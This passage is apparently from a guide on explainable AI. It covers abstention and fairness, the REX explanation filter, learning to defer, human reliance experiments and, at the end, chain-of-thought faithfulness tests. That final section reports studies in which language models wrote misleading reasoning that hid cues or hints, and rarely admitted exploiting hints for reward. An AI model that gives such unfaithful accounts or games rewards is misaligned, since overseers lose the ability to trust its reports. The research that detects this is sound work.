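Earlier research had already found misleading correlations in these datasets, so the results show that abstention can widen gaps, but not how often it does. Accuracy among decided cases also captures only part of the harm. Withholding an answer can't add a wrong one, and in the last row the number of wrong answers falls from 69 to 31 per 100 people. Whether that group ends up better off depends on what happens to the people the model refers, who make up a larger share of that group than of the first.

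As a remedy, Jones and colleagues tried making the model similarly accurate for all groups before adding a reject option. They used group DRO, a training method that minimises the average loss of the worst-performing group. Abstaining more often then improved the worst group's accuracy on every dataset, at a rate close to the reference. Group DRO requires each person's group label during training, but not when the model is in use.

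Others have since worked on the reject option itself. In 2021, Joshua Lee and colleagues proposed training models so that a given score means the same thing in every group, and showed that accuracy improves for all groups as the model abstains more often. Also in 2021, Nicolas Schreuder and Evgenii Chzhen proposed adjusting an already trained model to meet both fairness requirements and limits on how often it abstains.

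A hospital could also set and certify a separate threshold for each group. But if only 50 calibration cases from a small group pass the threshold, the upper bound on the error rate for such cases is 5.8% even if the model gets all 50 right. A US lender that set separate thresholds by race or sex would also be using a protected characteristic in the decision itself, which could violate the ban on disparate treatment.

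## Should a model also decline when its explanation is poor?

A reject option based on confidence or novelty can't catch a model that is confident and right for a bad reason. The newsgroup classifier that relied on the word "Posting" was usually right on held-out posts, which came from the same source as its training data and so weren't novel. Most of its answers would have passed both checks, but someone who looked at the explanations might have rejected them.

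Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, propose that a model should withhold a prediction when it can't give a satisfactory explanation for it. Their method, REX (short for "rejector of low-quality explanations"), uses a second model to estimate the quality of each explanation. If $z$ is the explanation of the prediction $f(x)$, $\phi$ is its estimated quality and $\tau$ is a threshold, the person receives

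$$\begin{cases} \bigl(f(x),\, z\bigr) & \text{if } \phi \ge \tau \\ \text{nothing} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The prediction and the explanation appear together or not at all.

### How REX works

1. Compute attributions for a set of past cases, and give each explanation a stability score and a faithfulness score. The stability score is the average correlation between explanations from ten separate runs on the same case. The faithfulness score is high only if the output barely changes when the software perturbs features with zero attribution and changes a lot when it perturbs the others.
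2. Ask people to label each explanation as good or poor. They can also flag individual features whose attributions look wrong.
3. Use the flags to create extra training examples. If a loan officer approves an explanation but flags the attribution for income, REX makes copies with slightly different attributions for income and labels them all good, because she approved the explanation despite that number. If she rejects an explanation, REX varies the attributions she didn't flag and labels the copies poor.
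4. Train a classifier to predict the labels from the attributions and the two scores. Stradiotti and colleagues use a support vector machine, a standard method that works with small datasets.
5. Choose the threshold. It can match the number of cases that people have time to decide themselves, or the share of poor explanations in the training data.

Step 3 is optional, and it raised performance by only about two percentage points on average.

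### Five benchmarks with simulated judgments

Stradiotti and colleagues measure success by AUROC, the probability that REX scores a randomly chosen good explanation above a randomly chosen poor one. Guessing gives 0.5. The measure doesn't depend on whether the predictions are right. They trained a linear model on each of five datasets, explained it with Kernel SHAP, and compared REX with four other ways of choosing what to withhold, including ones based on the model's confidence and the novelty of the case.

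| What the model predicts | Share of poor explanations | REX | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery for breast cancer | 33% | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Asleep or awake | 60% | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Gender, from attributes of photographs | 33% | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Income, from census data | 27% | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| Re-arrest (COMPAS) | 43% | 0.99 | 0.75 |

The highest of these figures are less impressive than they look, because no person judged the explanations. An explanation counted as good if it passed three automatic tests. The 10% with the lowest faithfulness scores failed the first test, and the 10% with the lowest stability scores failed the second. The third test used a rule to simulate plausibility. For COMPAS, the rule listed sex and race as features that should not matter, and an explanation passed only if it gave both an attribution of exactly zero. REX receives both scores and the attributions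 as inputs, so an AUROC of 0.99 mostly shows that a classifier can learn a simple rule from the values that the rule uses.

A filter that follows the COMPAS rule withholds the predictions whose explanations reveal the use of race and releases the others, even though the model used race for all of them. If a linear model gives race any weight, it does so for every defendant. Some explanations still showed zero for race, presumably because Stradiotti and colleagues limited the number of non-zero attributions.

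The comparison with confidence is also weaker than it seems. On the sleep data, confidence had an AUROC of 0.24, which means that the model was usually more confident when its explanation was poor. This is a strong inverse relationship, although Stradiotti and colleagues conclude that confidence and novelty are only weakly related to the quality of explanations. Withholding the most confident predictions first would have scored 0.76, almost the same as REX. Choosing that order requires labelled explanations, but REX needs those labels anyway. A fairer comparison would have used them to learn whether high or low confidence indicates a poor explanation.

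### Football shots with human judgments

To test this with real judgments, Stradiotti and colleagues trained a model to estimate the probability that a football shot results in a goal from five features, such as the distance to the goal and the goalkeeper's position. They recruited people who watch and play football, and showed them a diagram of each shot, the model's estimate, and arrows representing the attributions. Five people rated each of 1,050 explanations from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the way they would explain the estimate themselves. An explanation counted as poor if its average rating was below 3.

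REX reached an AUROC of 0.64, compared with 0.46 for confidence and 0.53 for the best competitor, which adapts an existing model of how people rate explanations. The difference is statistically significant, but 0.64 is too low for a dependable filter. If the scores of good and poor explanations follow normal distributions with the same spread, a threshold that withholds 20% of the good explanations would withhold only about 37% of the poor ones.

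Real use would probably be harder. The researchers excluded careless raters and dropped explanations whose ratings varied widely, which left 718 of the 1,050 explanations, but a hospital can't drop the cases on which its doctors disagree. Novelty scored 0.39 here, so raters tended to prefer the explanations of unusual shots. Reversing that score would have given 0.61.

### Uncertainty and the cause of a poor explanation

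Explanations are more likely to be unstable when a model is uncertain because it was trained on too few similar cases. Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026), in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, estimated this uncertainty by measuring how much the trees in a random forest disagree about a case. They counted a SHAP explanation as stable if noise in the input left its ranking of features largely unchanged. Their figures imply that about 65% of explanations were stable on a dataset of wines, 81% on one of dried beans and 88% on one of rice grains. Among the half of cases with the least disagreement, the shares were 73.5%, 99.6% and 100%. Dropping the other half also discarded around 40% of the stable explanations.

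Mikriukov and colleagues also argue that explanations are more faithful when uncertainty is low, since removing the top-ranked features changed the log-odds more in those cases. This evidence is weaker because the model tends to give more extreme predictions when its trees agree, so removing almost any feature might change them more. Removing randomly chosen features from the same cases would help settle the question.

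Their results don't remove the need for something like REX. If the training data contain a shortcut, such as a hospital tag that appears mostly on X-rays of sick patients, every tree can learn it. The trees then agree, the explanations are stable, and the uncertainty score doesn't reveal the shortcut.

Sometimes the explanation is wrong but the prediction is right, and withholding the prediction discards a good answer. Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon (2024), in *Selective Explanations*, start with a fast explainer, a model trained to predict attributions in a single step. They estimate which of the explainer's outputs are likely to be inaccurate and improve only those, by combining them with attributions computed from many queries. The user always gets a prediction and an explanation. But more computation doesn't help when the explanation correctly shows that the model relies on the wrong feature.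 REX labels both kinds of case "poor", so a bank can't tell from its score whether to rerun the explainer or distrust the model.

### What a filter trained on approval would hide

The football raters judged plausibility, so a filter trained on ratings like theirs might withhold explanations that are surprising but probably true, such as those that highlighted "Tobacco" in scanned documents. Withholding the predictions too could protect the people they affect, if the surprising reason is a bad one. But withholding the explanations also hides evidence of a fault. If a radiologist never sees the explanations that highlight the hospital tag on an X-ray, she will trust the system more than she should.

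People's approval of an explanation is also the wrong standard for a US lender, because Regulation B requires the lender to give the actual reason for refusing credit, however odd it sounds. A filter that withholds odd reasons would leave the lender with cases whose reasons sound right, whether or not they are the actual ones.

Keeping the two standards apart would be safer. The bank could withhold predictions whose explanations score badly on faithfulness, and send those with implausible explanations to someone responsible for finding faults in the model. Withholding predictions on this basis requires a good faithfulness metric. *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) shows that even graph neural networks designed to explain themselves can predict accurately while giving explanations unrelated to how they reach their answers, and proposes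 a new metric to detect such cases.

### Would withholding improve decisions?

Stradiotti and colleagues tested how well REX sorts explanations, but not whether it helps people make better decisions. *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment that comes closest to testing this. Participants judged whether a model had correctly answered a question about a photograph they couldn't see. Some saw only the model's explanation, some also saw a score for the explanation's quality, and some saw a random number presented as a score. Each condition had 30 participants and 300 judgments per dataset. On one of the two datasets, the best-performing score raised participants' accuracy by 11.1 percentage points over the explanation alone and reduced how often they believed wrong answers by 15.4 points.

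The random score is a valuable control, because any number on the screen might make people more careful. But He and colleagues showed scores and withheld nothing, and they left out "unsure" responses when they calculated accuracy. A test of REX would need people to decide cases with known outcomes under one of four randomly assigned conditions:

- they see every prediction and explanation
- REX withholds 20% of them
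- a confidence threshold withholds 20%
- the software withholds a random 20%

The accuracy figure has to include the cases that people decide alone, because a filter could otherwise raise it by removing hard cases. REX would be worth using if the second group did better than all the others. The researchers should also plant a fault in the model, such as reliance on a hospital tag, and record how long each group takes to notice it.

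REX could well do worse in this comparison. Stradiotti and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't optimise predictive performance, so many of the predictions it withholds may be right. If the model is right on 85% of the withheld cases and people on their own are right on 75%, withholding the predictions results in ten fewer correct decisions per 100 withheld cases than following the model. Stradiotti and colleagues suggest combining REX with an ordinary reject option. The combination would catch more wrong predictions but also leave people with more cases to decide.

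### Explaining why the model withheld its output

When a model with a reject option passes a case to a loan officer, the officer may reasonably ask why the model didn't decide it. Artelt, Brinkrolf and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Reject Options of Learning Vector Quantization Classifiers*, wrote that researchers had not yet considered this question. They proposed answering it with counterfactuals, which here describe a change to the case that would have led the model to decide. Their method covers classifiers that compare each case with stored typical examples. *Model Agnostic Local Explanations of Reject* (2022) looks for similar explanations for any classifier.

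Fernandes and Rocha (2026), in *Concisely Explaining the Doubt*, use abductive explanations instead, which here are sets of features that guarantee the model will withhold its output whatever the other features are. Their method, MINABRO, finds the shortest such set for a linear model that withholds its output when the score $s(x)$ lies between two thresholds, $t_-$ and $t_+$. Let $U_j$ be the most that feature $j$ could raise the score by moving from its actual value to any other permitted value, and $D_j$ the most it could lower it. A set $F$ of features can vary freely without changing the outcome if

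$$\sum_{j \in F} U_j \le t_+ - s(x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{j \in F} D_j \le s(x) - t_-$$

The explanation consists of the features outside $F$, so the shortest explanation leaves as many features free as possible.

Suppose an applicant's score is 0 and the bank's model withholds its output between −1.1 and 1.1.

| Feature | Most it could raise the score | Most it could lower the score |
|---|---|---|
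| Utilisation | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Income | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Length of credit history | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Delinquencies | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Income and credit history can both vary, because together they move the score by at most 1.0 in either direction. Utilisation and delinquencies are therefore enough to guarantee the referral. But if the software frees delinquencies first, it can't free any other feature without exceeding 1.1 in one direction. It then returns a three-feature explanation and can't drop any of the three, although a shorter explanation exists.

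When the model answers, the score has to stay on one side of a single threshold, so the software can sort the features by their effect and keep the largest until the answer is certain. When the model declines, the score has to stay between two thresholds and sorting isn't enough, so Fernandes and Rocha use integer programming. This can be very slow in the worst case but was fast in their tests on ten public datasets. Explaining a withheld output took less than 6 milliseconds on average for nine of the datasets and 167 milliseconds for the tenth, which contains images of handwritten digits. An earlier method, which also guarantees correctness but not the shortest explanation, took about 65 seconds per digit. The table shows the average number of features in the explanations for five of the datasets.

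| Dataset | Features | Withheld cases | MINABRO | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banknotes | 4 | 242 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Pima (diabetes) | 8 | 3 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Heart disease | 13 | 38 | 6.8 | 6.6 |
| Spam emails | 57 | 942 | 44.0 | 48.9 |
| Handwritten digits | 784 | 3 | 533 | 573 |

The heart disease figures can't both be right if the two methods explained the same cases under the same conditions, because the shortest explanation is never longer than any other correct one.

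Even the shortest explanations are often too long to be useful. Adding the two inequalities shows that the free features can together move the score by no more than the gap between the two thresholds, which was only 0.08 on the diabetes data. No feature could vary, so the explanation was the patient's entire file. Anchors, a popular method based on sampling, gave much shorter explanations, but they don't guarantee the outcome, and for the withheld digits they contained no features.

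A short explanation can also leave out what the loan officer most needs. If she knows only that utilisation and delinquencies guarantee the referral, she doesn't know which of them counts against the applicant or what to find out next. A counterfactual such as "with one fewer delinquency, the model would have approved the loan" is probably more useful, because it gives her an entry to check. MINABRO also doesn't cover inputs unlike the training data. A doctor who receives the blood reading of 20 needs to know that every training patient had a reading between 2 and 8.

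The guarantee also requires a linear model whose weights the software can read. Fernandes and Rocha suggest approximating a more complex model with a linear one near each case. The proof would then apply only to the approximation, and someone would still have to show that the black box behaves the same way.

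## Do explanations and referrals improve the decisions people make?

A doctor who reads a model's explanation still has to decide whether to follow the model, and when a model with a reject option declines a case, a person has to decide it instead. In experiments, explanations often make people more likely to follow a model, whether it is right or wrong. A referral prevents errors only if the person who receives the case does better on it than the model would have.

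### Trust and appropriate reliance

Trust is an attitude towards a system, while reliance is what a person does with its advice. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) argue for measuring the two separately, because people can trust a system highly without noticing when it is wrong. Reliance is appropriate when a person accepts correct advice and overrides wrong advice. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice.

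Questionnaires are a weak guide to how often people follow a system's recommendations. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's stated willingness to rely on a system correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its advice, so it explained about 18% of the variation.

To measure reliance directly, most experiments ask people to decide twice, before and after seeing the advice. Schemmer and colleagues defined two ratios for such data in 2023, which *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases with a wrong initial decision and correct advice in which the person ends up right. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases with a correct initial decision and wrong advice in which the person stays right.

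The table applies them to two imaginary doctors who give the same first answers to 100 yes-or-no cases. One weighs the advice, and the other always accepts it.

| First answer | Advice | Cases | Finally right, doctor who weighs advice | Finally right, doctor who always accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 15 | 20 |
| Right | Wrong | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | 0 | 0 |
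| Total | | 100 | 81 | 80 |

The first doctor's relative AI reliance is 15/20, or 75%, and her relative self-reliance is 6/12, or 50%. The second doctor's figures are 100% and 0%. Their accuracy is almost the same, so a study that reports only accuracy can't distinguish a doctor who checks the model from one who approves everything. Neither ratio counts the eight cases where doctor and model were both wrong from the start, because the advice didn't cause those errors.

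Asking participants for a first answer makes them think about the case before they see the advice, so a radiologist whose software displays its finding immediately may behave differently from them. Raees and Papangelis also found that 20 of the 22 experiments used novices and seven used a simulated system instead of a real model.

Attempts to make people better at accepting correct advice often make them worse at rejecting wrong advice, and vice versa. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people were more likely to accept correct advice when explanations included examples than when they were based on features. But the people who saw examples were also worse at rejecting wrong advice than those who saw no explanation. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) reports that cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they accept advice (for instance by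 delaying the explanation), reduces over-reliance but increases under-reliance.

### Feeling informed and being informed

People can also misjudge how much an explanation has taught them. In *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI*, John-Mathews (2021) asked 400 adults in France to imagine that a bank's algorithm had refused them credit, and randomly assigned them to four groups of 100. One group received no explanation. Another received the points table of a simple model, which let them add up the score themselves. The other two received post hoc explanations of a neural network. One of these groups got Shapley values, and the other got counterfactuals that stated which loan amount and duration would have reversed the refusal. Participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7 and then took two-question tests.

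| Explanation | Feels able to change the outcome (1–7) | Knows how to change it (out of 2) | Knows what counted for or against (out of 2) | Predicts other applications (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.97 | 0.49 | 1.06 | 0.78 |
| Points table | 4.84 | 1.36 | 1.36 | 1.22 |
| Shapley values | 4.46 | 0.55 | 1.52 | 0.80 |
| Counterfactuals | 4.86 | 1.05 | 1.16 | 0.56 |

The Shapley group felt better able to change the outcome than the group without an explanation, but did no better when tested on how to change it. They did best at identifying which features had counted against them, which is what Shapley values describe. Knowing a feature's contribution didn't tell them what would happen if that feature changed, just as the two banks' identical attributions didn't show that the banks would respond in opposite ways to paying down a card.

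The counterfactual group was worse than the uninformed group at predicting what would happen to other applications. John-Mathews suggests that counterfactuals drew attention to two features and away from the rest, which a lender could exploit. However, everyone judged the same application, and some of the right answers were counterintuitive. For example, asking for €3,500 instead of €1,500 improved the chance of approval, which few people would guess without the points table. The gaps between groups might be smaller for a more intuitive model.

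### Clinicians and a biased model

If explanations protect people from bad models, they should help most when a model is wrong for a reason an expert could recognise. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

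Each clinician saw two cases without a model and six with one. A standard model made the predictions for three of the six, and a model that the researchers had deliberately biased made them for the other three. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heatmaps showing which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced the model. Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without a model. The table shows the change in accuracy from that baseline, in percentage points.

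| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, clinicians lost 11.3 points, and the heatmaps recovered about 2.3 of them (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), which is not statistically significant. The heatmaps may offer some protection, but even a gain of 7.2 points would be well short of the loss.

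University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. Its heatmaps highlighted irrelevant signs such as low bone density, which were a clue to the bias. To benefit, a clinician had to notice the highlighted bone, realise that it was a proxy for age, and discount the prediction. The study used written cases instead of real patients. Clinicians might take more care on a ward, but they would also have less time.

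### When checking is cheap

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that such failures aren't inevitable. In their account, people weigh the effort of checking a prediction against the benefit of being right. If checking an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, many people will accept the prediction unchecked. An explanation should reduce over-reliance when it makes checking the prediction much easier than doing the task alone.

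In five studies, 731 participants had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. On easy mazes, people who saw explanations accepted the AI's wrong answers as often as people who saw only its predictions. On harder mazes, explanations reduced this over-reliance. The reduction was larger when the explanation was easier to follow. Paying people more for correct answers also made them less likely to accept wrong ones.

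A maze suits this theory unusually well, because anyone can trace a proposed route and see whether it reaches the exit. A loan officer who reads that delinquencies added 19 points to an applicant's risk can't check the prediction this way, because nobody will know for months whether the applicant repays. She can check whether the delinquencies are real, so the explanation may help her catch errors in the file. Medical images lie somewhere in between. A radiologist can look again at a highlighted spot, which may be why, in a 2024 study that Hatherley and colleagues cite, saliency maps made radiologists more likely both to follow correct predictions and to overrule wrong ones.

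### Medical studies from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies give some evidence that explanations improve decisions beyond what predictions alone achieve. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, a 2025 study of 76 dermatologists, found that balanced accuracy (the average of the rates for detecting melanomas and recognising harmless lesions) was 79.9% with predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations. The gain was statistically significant, but only 34 dermatologists improved, while 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. An earlier experiment with a similar system, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, found that predictions raised clinicians' accuracy from 66.2% to 72.3% and that explanations added no significant improvement.

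Most of the wider evidence in medical imaging is weak. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review from 2026, rated only eight studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and saliency maps. The gain from adding saliency maps was not statistically significant.

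The largest reported gain comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). The study randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each, either alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, a language model that also accepts images. Radiologists who saw a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. A ranked list of five possible diagnoses gave no significant gain over working alone.

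Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors, but their other results give little support for this. GPT-4 also got more cases right when asked for step-by-step reasoning (80%, compared with 75% for the plain output). That one extra correct case out of 20 could raise a radiologist's accuracy by up to five percentage points even if the explanation didn't help. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage in a regression that adjusted for whether the output was correct. But the advantage was no longer statistically significant when the researchers kept only the cases on which all three kinds of output were equally right or equally wrong, although this left fewer cases and excluded some where help mattered most.

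When the model's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, the radiologists adopted the wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% of the time with the plain output, so the reasoning didn't noticeably help them catch errors. With the ranked list, they adopted the model's wrong first choice 80.0% of the time.

Other recent experiments show the same pattern. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely more on predictions, but reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones, and accuracy didn't improve. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations increased appropriate reliance overall, though they affected how often people followed correct and incorrect advice about equally. Both can be true when most advice is correct. For example, if 80% of advice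 is correct and explanations make people follow all advice five percentage points more often, appropriate reliance rises four points from the correct advice and falls one point from the incorrect advice. The net gain is three points, even though people are no better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice.

The newer studies therefore change the answer for good models, whose explanations can add a few points of accuracy. They don't overturn the finding about biased models, because the gains came from systems that nobody had deliberately biased.

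### People and models against the better of the two

A hospital also needs to know whether its doctors and model do better together than either would alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

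| Comparison | Average effect (g) |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 |

People with AI usually did better than people without it, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. In one set of experiments, people identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 69%. On pictures of birds, people reached 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI.

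Explanations from the AI made no significant difference to these effects. But the results varied greatly between experiments, so the average does not reliably predict the effect in any particular hospital. The comparison is also slightly harsh when people and AI are about equally good, because the standard is whichever scored higher in the experiment.

In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision on every case after seeing the AI's output. A hospital whose model is more accurate than its doctors would lose accuracy this way, though it might keep the doctors in the process for other reasons, such as legal duties of human oversight. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend dividing the work instead, but only three of the experiments fixed in advance which parts people and AI would do. The average effect in those three was positive (+0.22) but far too uncertain to show whether dividing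 the work helps.

### What a referral has to achieve

With a reject option, a model decides the cases on which it is most confident and refers the rest to people. Suppose a model would make errors on 5% of 100,000 cases, or 5,000. It keeps the 80,000 cases on which it is most confident, with an error rate of 2%, and refers the other 20,000. It makes 1,600 errors on the cases it keeps, so it would have made the other 3,400 on the referred cases, an error rate of 17%.

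| Reviewers' error rate on referred cases | Their errors | Total errors | Reviews per error prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 1,400 | 3,000 | 10 |
| 12% | 2,400 | 4,000 | 20 |
| 15% | 3,000 | 4,600 | 50 |
| 17% | 3,400 | 5,000 | No gain |
| 20% | 4,000 | 5,600 | Referral adds errors |

The model's selective risk is 2% in every row, so a vendor could truthfully advertise that figure even if the hospital made more mistakes than before. The relevant number is the reviewers' error rate on the cases referred to them, which are likely to be harder than average. Reviewers who get 5% of ordinary cases wrong may well get 17% of referred cases wrong.

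Averages can also hide which referrals are worthwhile. Suppose reviewers err on 12% of the referred cases overall, and the 20,000 cases fall into two equal groups.

| Group | Cases | Model's error rate | Reviewers' error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 20% | 22% |
| B | 10,000 | 14% | 2% |

Referring both groups gives 4,000 errors, as before. If the hospital has time for only 10,000 reviews, a confidence threshold will select group A, where the model's confidence is lower, and there will be 5,200 errors, more than with no referrals. Referring group B instead gives 3,800 errors, fewer than referring both groups, and requires half as many reviews.

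### Learning to defer

Choosing group B requires estimating the reviewers' accuracy as well as the model's. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) calls this approach learning to defer and gives the example of a model with low confidence on melanomas without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should still make the prediction. If the doctor is good at recognising some other condition, the model should refer those cases more readily than its own confidence suggests.

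Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, write the error rate of the whole system as

$$L(h,r) = P\bigl(h(X) \ne Y,\ r(X) = 0\bigr) + P\bigl(M \ne Y,\ r(X) = 1\bigr)$$

where $h(X)$ is the model's answer, $M$ is the expert's answer, $Y$ is the truth, and $r(X)$ is 1 when the model defers. The rule that minimises this is to defer on case $x$ when

$$\max_y P(Y = y \mid x) \ \le\ P(M = Y \mid x)$$

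The left side is the chance that the best possible model answer is right, and the right side is the chance that the expert is right. The expert's accuracy reflects anything the expert may know that the model doesn't, such as how the patient looks.

Chow's rule replaces the right side with a fixed threshold of $1-c$, where $c$ is the loss assigned to a referral. Madras and colleagues prove that this is a special case, which applies when the expert's expected loss is constant. In the example, setting $c$ to 0.17 gives a threshold of 83%. The hospital would then do the reverse of what is best by referring group A, where the model is right 80% of the time, and leaving group B to the model, which is right 86% of the time there.

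*Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) describes a deferral cost that combines the expert's errors with a fixed amount for the expert's time. If the hospital counts each review as 5% as bad as an error, it should refer a case only when the reviewers' error rate is at least five percentage points below the model's. The gap in group B is 12 points, so the hospital should refer those cases. Across all 20,000 cases the gap is exactly five points, so someone who looked only at the overall figure would conclude that referral was barely worthwhile.

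Mozannar and Sontag learn the rule by treating "defer" as one more possible answer. They train on past cases with both the true answer and the expert's answer. In each case, training raises the score of the true answer, and if the expert was right, it also raises the score of deferral. They prove that minimising this training loss leads to the best rule above if the class of models is unrestricted.

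Training the model and the deferral rule together matters when the model is too simple to handle every case. In one example, an expert classifies the larger of two groups perfectly. A simple model trained alone is fitted to both groups and does badly on both, whereas one trained with the deferral rule can defer the larger group to the expert and fit only the smaller. A hospital that buys a black box can't retrain it this way, but it can train a second model to predict when its own doctors will be right, then compare that prediction with the black box's confidence.

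Deferral can also reduce or increase unfairness. Madras and colleagues point out that if a doctor's decisions are biased against a group, a less biased model should defer less often on that group's cases. A confidence threshold might make the model defer more often on them, since models tend to be least confident about the groups on which they perform worst. However, the experiments by Madras and colleagues used simulated decision-makers, and Mozannar and Sontag's chest X-ray experiments used artificial experts.

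In 2023, Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues came closer to clinical practice with CoDoC, which learns from past cases when to use an existing diagnostic model's answer and when to defer to a clinician. From the model, it needs only a confidence score. On stored UK mammograms, it reduced false positives by 25% without missing more cancers and reduced clinicians' workload by 66%, compared with the usual reading by two people. But this was a calculation from existing records, so it assumes that clinicians would read the referred mammograms as accurately as they had in the past.

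### Workload and the model's answer

That assumption can fail if referrals arrive faster than people can review them. In the example with 20,000 referred cases, each percentage point that haste adds to the reviewers' error rate means 200 more errors. A rise from 12% to 17% would cancel the benefit. The hospital should measure reviewers' accuracy at the workload it plans to give them, and measure it again if that workload changes. Researchers have begun to include workload in the method. A 2025 paper cited in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) covers both how work is distributed and cases where an expert's answer is missing.

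The hospital must also decide whether to show reviewers the answer the model would have given. That answer is right in 16,600 of the 20,000 referred cases and wrong in the other 3,400. Suppose reviewers who don't see it make errors in 12% of cases, whether the model is right or wrong, and that seeing it lowers their error rate to 6% when the model is right.

| Reviewers' error rate when the model's answer is wrong | Errors with a right answer shown | Errors with a wrong answer shown | Total on referred cases |
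|---|---|---|---|
| Answer hidden (12%) | – | – | 2,400 |
| 30% | 996 | 1,020 | 2,016 |
| 41% | 996 | 1,394 | 2,390 |
| 50% | 996 | 1,700 | 2,696 |

Showing the answer helps only if wrong answers mislead reviewers less than about 41% of the time. Radiologists in the GPT-4 experiment were below that threshold when they saw the plain output, adopting 25% to 31% of wrong diagnoses, but above it when they saw the ranked list, adopting 63% to 80%. Their full error rates on those cases would be somewhat higher, because someone who rejects one wrong diagnosis may choose another.

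A hospital could ask reviewers to record their own answer before seeing the model's. This takes longer, but it would let the hospital calculate both reliance ratios for its own staff and find out whether seeing the model's answer helps them.

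## How far do these methods carry over to language models?

Researchers designed most of the methods covered so far for models that return a number or one of a few labels. A language model returns text, so it can word the same correct answer in several ways, such as "14 days" or "two weeks" when a tenant asks how long she has to appeal against an eviction. Many reject options use a model's probabilities as their confidence score, but providers often don't expose these when they sell access to a language model. Proofs are also hard to carry over. A bank can prove that its credit model never lowers the estimated risk when delinquencies rise, but a language model that reads the whole loan file as text has no single delinquency input to constrain.

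Reject options carry over better, because they only need labelled cases and a score that ranks good answers above bad ones. A language model can also write its own explanation, and researchers have to test whether it accurately describes the model.

### Testing written reasoning

Many language models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. It reads like a record of how the model reached the answer, but it can leave out whatever actually decided the matter. The most common test changes the input, as the faithfulness metrics for attributions do:

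1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor favours C.
3. Keep the cases where the answer changes to the hinted one.
4. Count how often the reasoning in those cases acknowledges the hint.

A bank could run this test by adding a note to a loan file saying that a colleague would refuse the applicant. If the model's recommendation changes to a refusal but its reasoning covers only income, the reasoning has left out the deciding factor.

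In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 misleading cues, such as a suggested answer. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points on 13 reasoning tasks, and the models wrote plausible arguments for the wrong answers without mentioning the cue. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. When further training led a model to exploit hints for reward, it mentioned this in its reasoning in less than 2% of cases.

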